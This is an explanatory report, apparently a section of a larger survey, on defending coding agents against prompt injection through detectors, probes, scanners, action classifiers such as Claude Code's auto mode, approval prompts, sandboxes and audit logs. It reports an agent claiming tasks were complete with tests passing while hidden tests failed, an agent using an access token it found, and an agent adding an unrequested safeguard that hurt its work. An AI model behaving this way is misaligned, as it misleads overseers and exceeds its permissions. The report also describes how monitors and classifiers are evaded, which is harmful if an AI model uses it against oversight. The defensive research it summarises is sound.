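Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By this definition, the same sentence can be an injection in one session and part of the job in another, so a detector given only the text can't always distinguish the two. Adding the user's request may not be enough either, as in Mira's case.

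Formatting also causes false positives. Liu tested detectors on excerpts from ordinary GitHub READMEs, and PIGuard, a widely used classifier, flagged 24.6% of them. The flagged excerpts were full of tables, badges and links rather than instructions, and removing the markup lowered the rate to 5.6%. Liu excluded two other detectors from the study because they flagged every harmless README excerpt.

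False facts are even harder for detectors to catch, because text such as a forged error log may contain no instructions or suspicious wording.

### What happens when attacks are rare

In a hypothetical example, an agent reads a million tool outputs, 100 of which are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

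In general, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of outputs that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. A perfect detection rate would add one correct alarm to the 99, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would make about half of all alarms correct.

Nobody knows p, the share of what coding agents read that contains an injection. If it matched the rate on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would flag a real injection. For a project that someone is attacking, p could be much higher.

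With error rates like these, blocking every flagged output is impractical. If an agent reads 100 harmless outputs in a session and the detector's mistakes are independent, the detector has a 63% chance of blocking at least one. An agent that can't see a test result may be unable to finish the task.

A false alarm does less damage when the detector only adds a warning, because the agent still gets the text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. Anthropic gives error rates for its separate check on actions but none for this probe. If 99 warnings in 100 were false, a person would soon ignore them, and an agent that heeded them all would distrust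 a lot of useful error messages.

The detector can also pass what it flags to a slower second check. At one second per output, checking the 10,098 alarms in the example would take under three hours, while checking all million outputs would take more than eleven days. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 98 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain, so about half the remaining alarms would be real attacks. Real detectors will do worse, because both checks are likely to misclassify the same text.

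Small trials can't show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. One of Liu's test sets has 339 harmless outputs. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of almost 0.9%, about 90 times the 0.01% at which half its alarms would be correct.

### Widely used classifiers

Liu tested fifteen classifiers and two reviewer models on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. To get outputs known to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and ran the calls again, counting an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

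In the table, the first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the same test set.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
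| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the detectors tested, but at its default threshold it would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. It gave its highest possible injection score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

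PIGuard's training data largely explains its BIPIA result, since it included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Those inputs contained none of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks that were not in its training data, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on material that looked like tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that were most likely to contain them.

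The detectors' ranking by false positive rate was much more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than their ranking by detection rate. The correlation was 0.67 for false positives and 0.28 for detection, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. A team can therefore learn something useful by running a detector on its own agent's ordinary tool outputs, which requires no attacks.

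Every detector missed a large share of some kinds of attack. The hardest attacks to catch asked for an unrelated but harmless task, much as a stranger might ask for a green calendar. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

The two reviewer models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best classifiers did. This is weak evidence against reviewer models in general, because both were small models from 2024 and Liu tried only one wording of the question. A current frontier model would probably do better, at a higher price.

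Liang and colleagues, who developed SIEVE, tested an older kind of classifier in a working agent on AgentDojo. They reported that it cut the average attack success rate from 12.0% to 2.3%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.7% to 53.6%, roughly the drop one would expect from Liu's figures for the older classifiers.

Neither agent benchmark involves programming, so these rates may not hold for a coding agent. Liu also chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs used for testing, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

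### Activation probes

Earlier studies reported excellent results for probes. Kale and Vishwanath rebuilt the probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) and tested it on six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each. On the usual test, the probe's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

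They then built a detector that used only seven numbers, such as the number of messages in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 without examining the model or reading the text. The usual test was easy to pass because attacks in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar warning about an agent that works from screenshots, although its test set was small.

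For a fairer test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also used look-alikes, which have the attack's formatting but a harmless message. Other samples contained harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes added to the training data.

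| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, familiar applications | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| Retrained, familiar applications | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |
| Standard, new applications | 70% | 94% | 82% | 80% |
| Retrained, new applications | 6% | 10% | 15% | 82% |

These are medians over the six models. The false alarm rates use the default threshold. The last column uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counts only attacks that the agent fell for. Most of the improvement in that column for familiar applications came from a different way of fitting the probe, which reached 91% even with the old training data. The new data mainly reduced false alarms.

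Even the retrained probe flagged a third of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. This matters for code, where such instructions are everywhere.

Kale and Vishwanath also estimated how long the second checks would take if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, a far higher share than in the invented example. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, and the retrained one would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the retrained one.

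A simple text classifier trained on the same improved data distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the retrained probe did. But its threshold did not carry over to new applications, where it flagged 38% of successful attacks and the probe flagged 82%. Once Kale and Vishwanath reset both thresholds using the new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. A team that can calibrate a detector on its own data may therefore not need a probe. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which probes learned to recognise which dataset an example came from and did substantially worse on datasets left out of their training.

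### CodeSentinel

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built specifically for code. The detector divides a file into its grammatical parts and examines those that can influence a model but do little in the program, such as comments, quoted text and names. Three layers check each of these parts in turn, and a part that one layer flags skips the slower layers after it.

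1. Pattern rules look for suspicious phrases and characters, and for prominent blocks that are barely connected to the rest of the program.
2. A small local model measures how surprising each token is, as −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The layer flags parts that are much more surprising than clean parts of the same type.
3. For the remaining suspicious parts, CodeSentinel replaces the part with something neutral and measures how far the local model's prediction shifts. A large shift suggests that the part was steering the model.

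CodeSentinel then removes or neutralises the flagged parts in the copy that the coding model will read, leaving the file itself alone.

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on paired clean and malicious samples from six published families of attack. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious parts found with the share of alarms that were correct. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80, ahead of CodeGarrison (0.70), DePA (0.51) and KillBadCode (0.30). The comparison somewhat favors CodeSentinel, since DePA was designed to clean training datasets. F1 also depends on how common attacks are. They are far rarer in real use than in this test, so a much larger share of alarms would be false and the score would drop.

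Cleaning the code cut attack success by about two-thirds on three commercial models: from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three are small models, and their makers have since released more capable ones.

Unpoisoned code still compiled after cleaning, but results on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests code completion in larger projects, exact matches fell by nearly a third, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to changes in surface wording. Even those changes might hinder a coding agent, because it often has to quote a line exactly to edit it.

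The attacks in this trial mostly aimed to mislead a model that completes or audits code. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeSentinel doesn't fully handle long-running agents or attacks spread over many files. It also works only on source code, so it would not help with the prose of Mira's bug report.

### Scanners for tool descriptions and skills

Scanners run before the agent starts, so they can be slow, but they can't check anything that arrives later. Three trials measured how well they work. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on agents' skill packages. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran a Cisco scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 sessions with MCP servers.

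| Trial | Scanner | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | YARA pattern rules | 91% | 82% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local settings | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
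| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Simple word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Cisco's MCP scanner, pattern rules only | 15.9% | 16.3% |

No scanner in the table combines a high detection rate with a low false positive rate. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, and the MCP scanner did no better than flagging sessions at random. The MCP scanner reads only tool descriptions, so it couldn't detect the tampering that was in the tools' code. Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one trial and 2.5% in another, with different settings and different skills, so a single published figure is a poor guide to how well a scanner works.

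Scanners rarely agree, which limits the value of combining them. *After the Party* (2026) examined 61,990 listings in the public registry of skills for the assistant OpenClaw, all of which three scanners had checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking everything that any scanner flagged would remove more than a third of the listings. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found agreement barely above chance in the same registry, partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which looks for conventional malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. SkillSpector raised most of the alarms for skills that the registry judged merely suspicious.

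### Sending only the doubtful cases to a second check

SIEVE applies the idea of a second check to the agent's proposed actions instead of the text it reads. Calls that don't match its graph of expected calls go to a second layer, which scores each one by a weighted sum:

0.7 × (necessity for the user's task) + 0.1 × (relevance) + 0.1 × (reliability of the source) + 0.1 × (1 − risk of the tool)

Each item is scored from 0 to 1. SIEVE approves a call with an overall score of 0.8 or more, blocks one with 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between. A language model scores necessity, which affects the overall score most. Even with perfect scores on every other item, a call needs a necessity score of about 0.71 to be approved.

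Liang and colleagues compared this arrangement with a version that sent every monitored action to the second layer. Selective checking reduced the number of second-layer checks from 3.60 to 2.05 per task and the time from 2.74 to 2.07 seconds. The agent completed 97.5% of the tasks that contained no attack with both versions.

SIEVE lowered the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94% (19 of 320 attacks) on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the right action from material it finds during the task. In all 19, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document, event or skill, and the attacker had replaced the genuine instructions entirely, so SIEVE had nothing to compare the replacements with. Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need outside proof of what the source originally contained. A forged error log would need the same kind of proof.

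### When attackers adapt to the detector

Most of these trials used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who knew about the probe.

Defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that attackers in that study succeeded more than 90% of the time. It also cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues of eight defences against indirect injection, in which attackers beat each defence more than half the time. Not all of the defences in these studies were detectors, and the attackers often knew more about them than an outsider would. The results show what a capable, persistent attacker can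 achieve rather than how often a typical attempt succeeds.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The trial measured whether a model would reveal secrets, not whether a detector could screen tool outputs, but it supports the general point that a persistent attacker can get past defences that hold at first.

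CodeSentinel's score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74 when Cheng and colleagues tested it against three adaptive attacks. They label this score F1 in the text but AUROC in the table. If it is AUROC, 0.62 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. SIEVE held up better, with attack success rising only from 5.94% to 7.5%, but the test allowed just one rewrite of each attack, and a real attacker with a copy of the system could keep trying.

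### What a fallible detector is still good for

These results rule out a detector as the only defence, but it is still useful. Adapting an attack to evade a detector takes skill, time and usually some access to the detector, and many attackers won't make the effort. Most of the injections people have found on the public web are crude, and detectors handle that kind best.

Safeguards partly protected Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so that test could not show a benefit from adding them. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

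It also helps to back up a detector with a different kind of control. In Claude Code's auto mode, the check on actions doesn't receive tool outputs, so planted text can't reach it directly. Anthropic argues that an injection must therefore get past the probe that screens what the agent reads and also lead the agent to propose an action that the second check classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. An attacker who can test against both will try to find an injection that gets past both.

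Alarms can also help investigators if the detector saves a copy of the text it flags, in case the attacker deletes the original. A single alarm is probably false, but several about the same account or tracker within a day would be worth having a person investigate.

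## Monitoring and limiting what the agent does

Text that can mislead a coding agent often looks ordinary, but seriously harmful actions are fewer and easier to describe. To leak Mira's passwords, her agent has to open the file that holds them and send the contents somewhere, whatever it has read. The harness carries out both steps, so it can check each one first.

### How an action check works

Suppose a bug report has led Mira's agent to propose uploading the project's settings file to an outside website. Before running the tool call, the harness does roughly the following:

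1. It compares the call with the deny rules. In Claude Code, according to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), these come first and override any allow rule that also matches.
2. It looks for other rules that apply. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, while an ask rule always produces one.
3. If no rule allows the call, a person or a second model compares it with the user's request and with a policy. Mira asked for a leap-day repair, which doesn't require uploading her settings.
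4. The harness runs the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. If it blocks the call, it tells the model, which can try another way.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, a check based on them blocks safe work, and if they are too fine, they need ongoing maintenance.

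*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes another weakness of checking one call at a time. One rule may reasonably let the agent read a settings file, and another may let it post a comment on the bug tracker. The agent can then publish Mira's settings by reading the file and posting its contents in a comment, without breaking either rule.

### What people approve

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they either read plans more closely or find more in them to disagree with.

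Anthropic also tested human reviewers by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

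The testers were working in someone else's test environment and risked nothing of their own, so a developer guarding real passwords might refuse more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a product to promote. These caveats don't as easily explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

User review fails partly because approval prompts don't always make clear what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an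 Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts for file edits and plans are the most informative, while the most common kind, a bare one-line command, is the least.

Many developers respond by turning off permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and that most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Without an automatic reviewer, these developers would probably let their agents act with no review.

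Asking for approval less often might help. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), several approval designs completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But the approvers were simulated, and the paper cautions that fewer prompts help only if the ones that matter remain.

Another idea is to have people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who were not programmers. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request. Those who had written rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who decided on each action as it came up. The rule writers had chosen "ask" 114 of 140 times, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. A person had approved 133 of the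 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group.

Yan's participants were doing everyday tasks with no attacker involved, so the effects may differ in size for developers. Still, a rule that requires the agent to ask a person depends on that person answering correctly.

Users can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. This may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a password to an attacker.

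### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is one part of a layered defence. The first layer is the agent's own model, whose training gives it some resistance to planted instructions. The second is the input probe, which adds a warning to suspicious tool output. The last is a classifier, a second model that checks proposed actions against what the user asked for.

Most actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, since the developer can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. A downloaded project's settings can't turn on auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

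The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations, which could otherwise lead it to approve a bad action. By default, it trusts only the current repository. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, including sending internal data outside, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions.

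After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user for input. If no user is present, it ends the session. The classifier also runs when one agent hands work to another, and again when the results come back, because the second agent may have read malicious content in between. A suspicious result still reaches the first agent, but with a warning attached.

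These measures wouldn't have protected Mira's blue calendar. Changing the default colour is an edit inside the project, so the classifier wouldn't have examined it.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

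The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the mistakes were independent. The agent can usually recover from a mistaken block by trying another approach. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

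In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. This kind of error is worrying for injection because if Mira tells her agent to "deal with" a stranger's report, the classifier could treat her words as consent to whatever the report requests.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because people choose their own mode and may choose differently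 for risky work.

Ordinary attack tests count only the actions that an agent proposes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead presented five defences with actions that a task didn't need and measured how many each would allow, giving more weight to harmful ones. Auto mode allowed 30% by weight, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four. A list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36%. Auto mode would also have allowed the actions behind 74 of 581 AgentDojo attacks, had the agent proposed them.

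But auto mode lowered task completion by only 3.4 percentage points, while AC4A, one of the stricter defences, lowered it by 35 or 46 points depending on the model it used. Auto mode is meant to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, not every unnecessary action. AgentDojo's tasks also include banking and email, so the 30% may not hold for code. The result still shows how much auto mode depends on the agent's model not proposing harmful actions.

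### Why a test found 0% and a researcher found 60–80%

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data.

| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0.00% |
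| The same models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex figure may already have been out of date.

The second row matters as much as the first. If each of the three Claude models faced 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. The models resisted almost everything without auto mode, so auto mode had very little to improve. The test is therefore good evidence about the whole product but weak evidence about the classifier. For Codex, automatic review cut successes by more than two-thirds.

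According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, in small samples of five runs each. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary has to come from operating-system isolation and control over outgoing connections.

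Both figures can be true because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks worked. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not change in response to auto mode. Rehberger measured how often one successful attack worked when repeated. The Arena competition showed a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted almost every attempt but failed at least once in about a third of scenarios.

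The samples are also small enough that the two results could be compatible. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are far from independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable without the test finding one. The other result, three successes in five runs, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

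Another test confirms that the model's attack success rate is not always zero. The Decoder reports that in a general injection test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. Before Rehberger published, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That may have been true of the attacks Anthropic knew about. A developer can reasonably expect auto mode to stop most crude injections, but should plan for a patient attacker to get past it sometimes.

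### Safety guidance given to the agent

A simpler measure is to give the agent instructions on how to behave. SkillShield, by Wu and colleagues, is a security policy of up to 10,000 characters that stays in the system prompt for the whole session. A language model writes it beforehand, either from known attacks or from records of an unprotected agent's failures. The policy contains a list of warning signs, such as particular commands or file locations, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests completely.

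On RedCode, a benchmark of harmful programming requests, the general version of SkillShield lowered the average success rate of harmful commands across six models from 67.4% to 43.6%. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, did about as well at 42.7% but requires running a second model. A policy written for one known type of threat lowered the rate to 14.5%, but few developers know in advance which type they'll face.

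Much of the difference came from how the policy was written. When Wu and colleagues had a model write a single policy for a group of related threats, 36.2% of the harmful commands succeeded. The rate fell to 26.5% when they instead joined the narrow policies together and cut the result to the same length. The model's more polished version had apparently lost concrete details that the agents needed.

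SkillShield rarely made models refuse ordinary programming tasks. In the version based on known attacks, the general policy led models to refuse about 0.14% of 731 such tasks on safety grounds. Some versions based on recorded failures led to more refusals, and one made a model refuse 16.3% of the tasks. The researchers did not check whether the agents could still finish the tasks.

These results provide little evidence about Mira's problem, because RedCode puts the harmful instruction in the request itself, and Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions planted in project files. The policy is also in the same context as the attacker's text, so its effect depends on the model continuing to follow the policy.

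*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written guidance with enforcement more directly. Dhuri put a 278-word rules file in small test projects and gave three agents chances to break the rules, for example by following a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere. A gate (a filter with no language model in it) stood between the agents and the test service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests they sent.

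Because of an error in a script, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the gate in most of these tests. The trial therefore can't show whether the file alone would have changed the agents' behaviour. It does show that such guidance can hurt an agent's performance. Codex followed one rule by adding an extra safeguard that the tasks didn't call for, and the share of hidden tests its code passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores barely changed.

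### Limits that hold when the agent is deceived

A gate like Dhuri's works the same way whether or not an attacker has misled the model. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured several limits of this kind in six products, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They planted misleading material in 23 programming tasks, ran each task with a setting on and off, and checked both the harm done and the work completed. All six products ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so the differences between them reflect the software around the model.

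| Setting switched on | Change in attack success | Change in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything automatically | +66.4 points | +18.3 points |
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| List of permitted commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Restriction to certain folders | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Permissions for MCP tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
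| Treating the project as untrusted | −35.0 | −20.0 |

The tasks differed from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the settings. Read-only mode looks weak mainly because few attacks succeeded in its tasks even without it (8.3%, falling to 0.8% with it).

Attack success was 29.2% when a second language model reviewed the agent's requests and 95.6% under "Approve everything". This is evidence for automatic review, not for human approval. The 95.6% also partly reflects how readily GLM-5.2 followed the planted text, and a more resistant model would have had a lower rate without review.

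#### Sandboxes and network lists

Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks in the tasks tested, but almost all of the lost work needed the network. Anthropic also complains that sandboxes, though safe, take a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring. A list of permitted addresses is a sensible compromise, because it lets the agent download packages from the usual sites but blocks connections to other servers.

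An allow-list of sites can't stop an agent from leaking data through a permitted site. In the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations, the agent posted the private data on the same service the developer was using. A coding agent's allow-list will almost always include that service.

Command lists have a similar gap. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could sometimes use a permitted tool to perform a forbidden operation, and they advise vendors to test for this. The list of forbidden commands still improved the agents' work, because some of the attacks had been making it worse. About half of the gain came from reports that no longer contained a secret key.

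#### Credentials and read-only connections

An agent can't leak a password it never had, which is why OpenAI removes secrets in the cloud and Invariant Labs advises limiting which repositories an agent can access. Credentials should also expire quickly, so that a stolen copy no longer works by the time someone tries it.

Agents can expose or use credentials they find, even when no attacker prompts them to. In Dhuri's study, the test software accidentally left keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four while listing its settings in one run, though no agent used another company's key. In a separate test without the rules file, one agent found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs.

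A read-only connection restricts the agent less than the read-only mode in the table, which stops it from changing anything. Mira could let her agent read the bug tracker but not post there, and still let it edit her code. That would close one way for private data to get out, and she would lose only the agent's replies to users. Zhu and colleagues tested no settings for how long a credential lasts or how much it unlocks, so the benefit of narrow credentials rests on reasoning rather than on their measurements.

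#### Separate agents for untrusted content

A team can also have one agent read bug reports from strangers and another fix the bugs. The reading agent doesn't need passwords, network access or permission to edit, and it passes a short description of the bug to the other agent. This is a less strict version of the information-flow designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner. As in those designs, the text passed on may still contain the attacker's request.

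The two agents also have to be kept from affecting each other through anything they share. Cline's issue-sorting agent was separate from the process that published Cline's software, but a weakness in the build system connected them. Shared memory would connect two agents in the same way.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is compatible with the evidence on approval, because a person who sees two important requests a day is better able to read them carefully than one who has already answered fifty.

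### What to record

No combination of these limits stops every attack, so someone will eventually have to work out what an agent did and why. Five kinds of record make this possible.

| Record | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| The source of each piece of context, with its author, the time and a copy of the text | Find the planted text even if the attacker has since changed it |
| Each tool call with its full arguments and result | See what the agent did, and which data it handled |
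| Each approval, with the rule, model or person behind it and what the prompt showed | Tell a bad rule from a hurried click |
| Changes to memory and instruction files, with the session that made them | Follow an attack from one session to the next |
| Outgoing connections, including refused ones | Find out whether anything left, and where it went |

The arguments of a tool call matter because the tool's name doesn't show whether the agent sent an ordinary reply or leaked data. The source of the text matters because a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether a stranger wrote it or a malicious tool added it on the way.

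These records should be kept where the agent can't alter them. Dhuri judged every run from such records and treated the agent's own summary only as a claim. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete with all tests passing, while its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, but an investigator who relied on the summary would have been misled. The logs will also collect passwords and private code, so they need protection too.

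Zhu and colleagues confirmed audit logging in 22 of 40 coding products, and it was on by default in 20 of them. They could not confirm it in the other 18. They count any record of security-relevant actions and decisions as audit logging, including Qwen Code's session recordings. A session recording should show that the agent read a bug report, but it may not show who wrote the report or whether the author later edited it. Zhu and colleagues did not include logging in their trials, so they have no figures on whether it helps anyone catch an attack.

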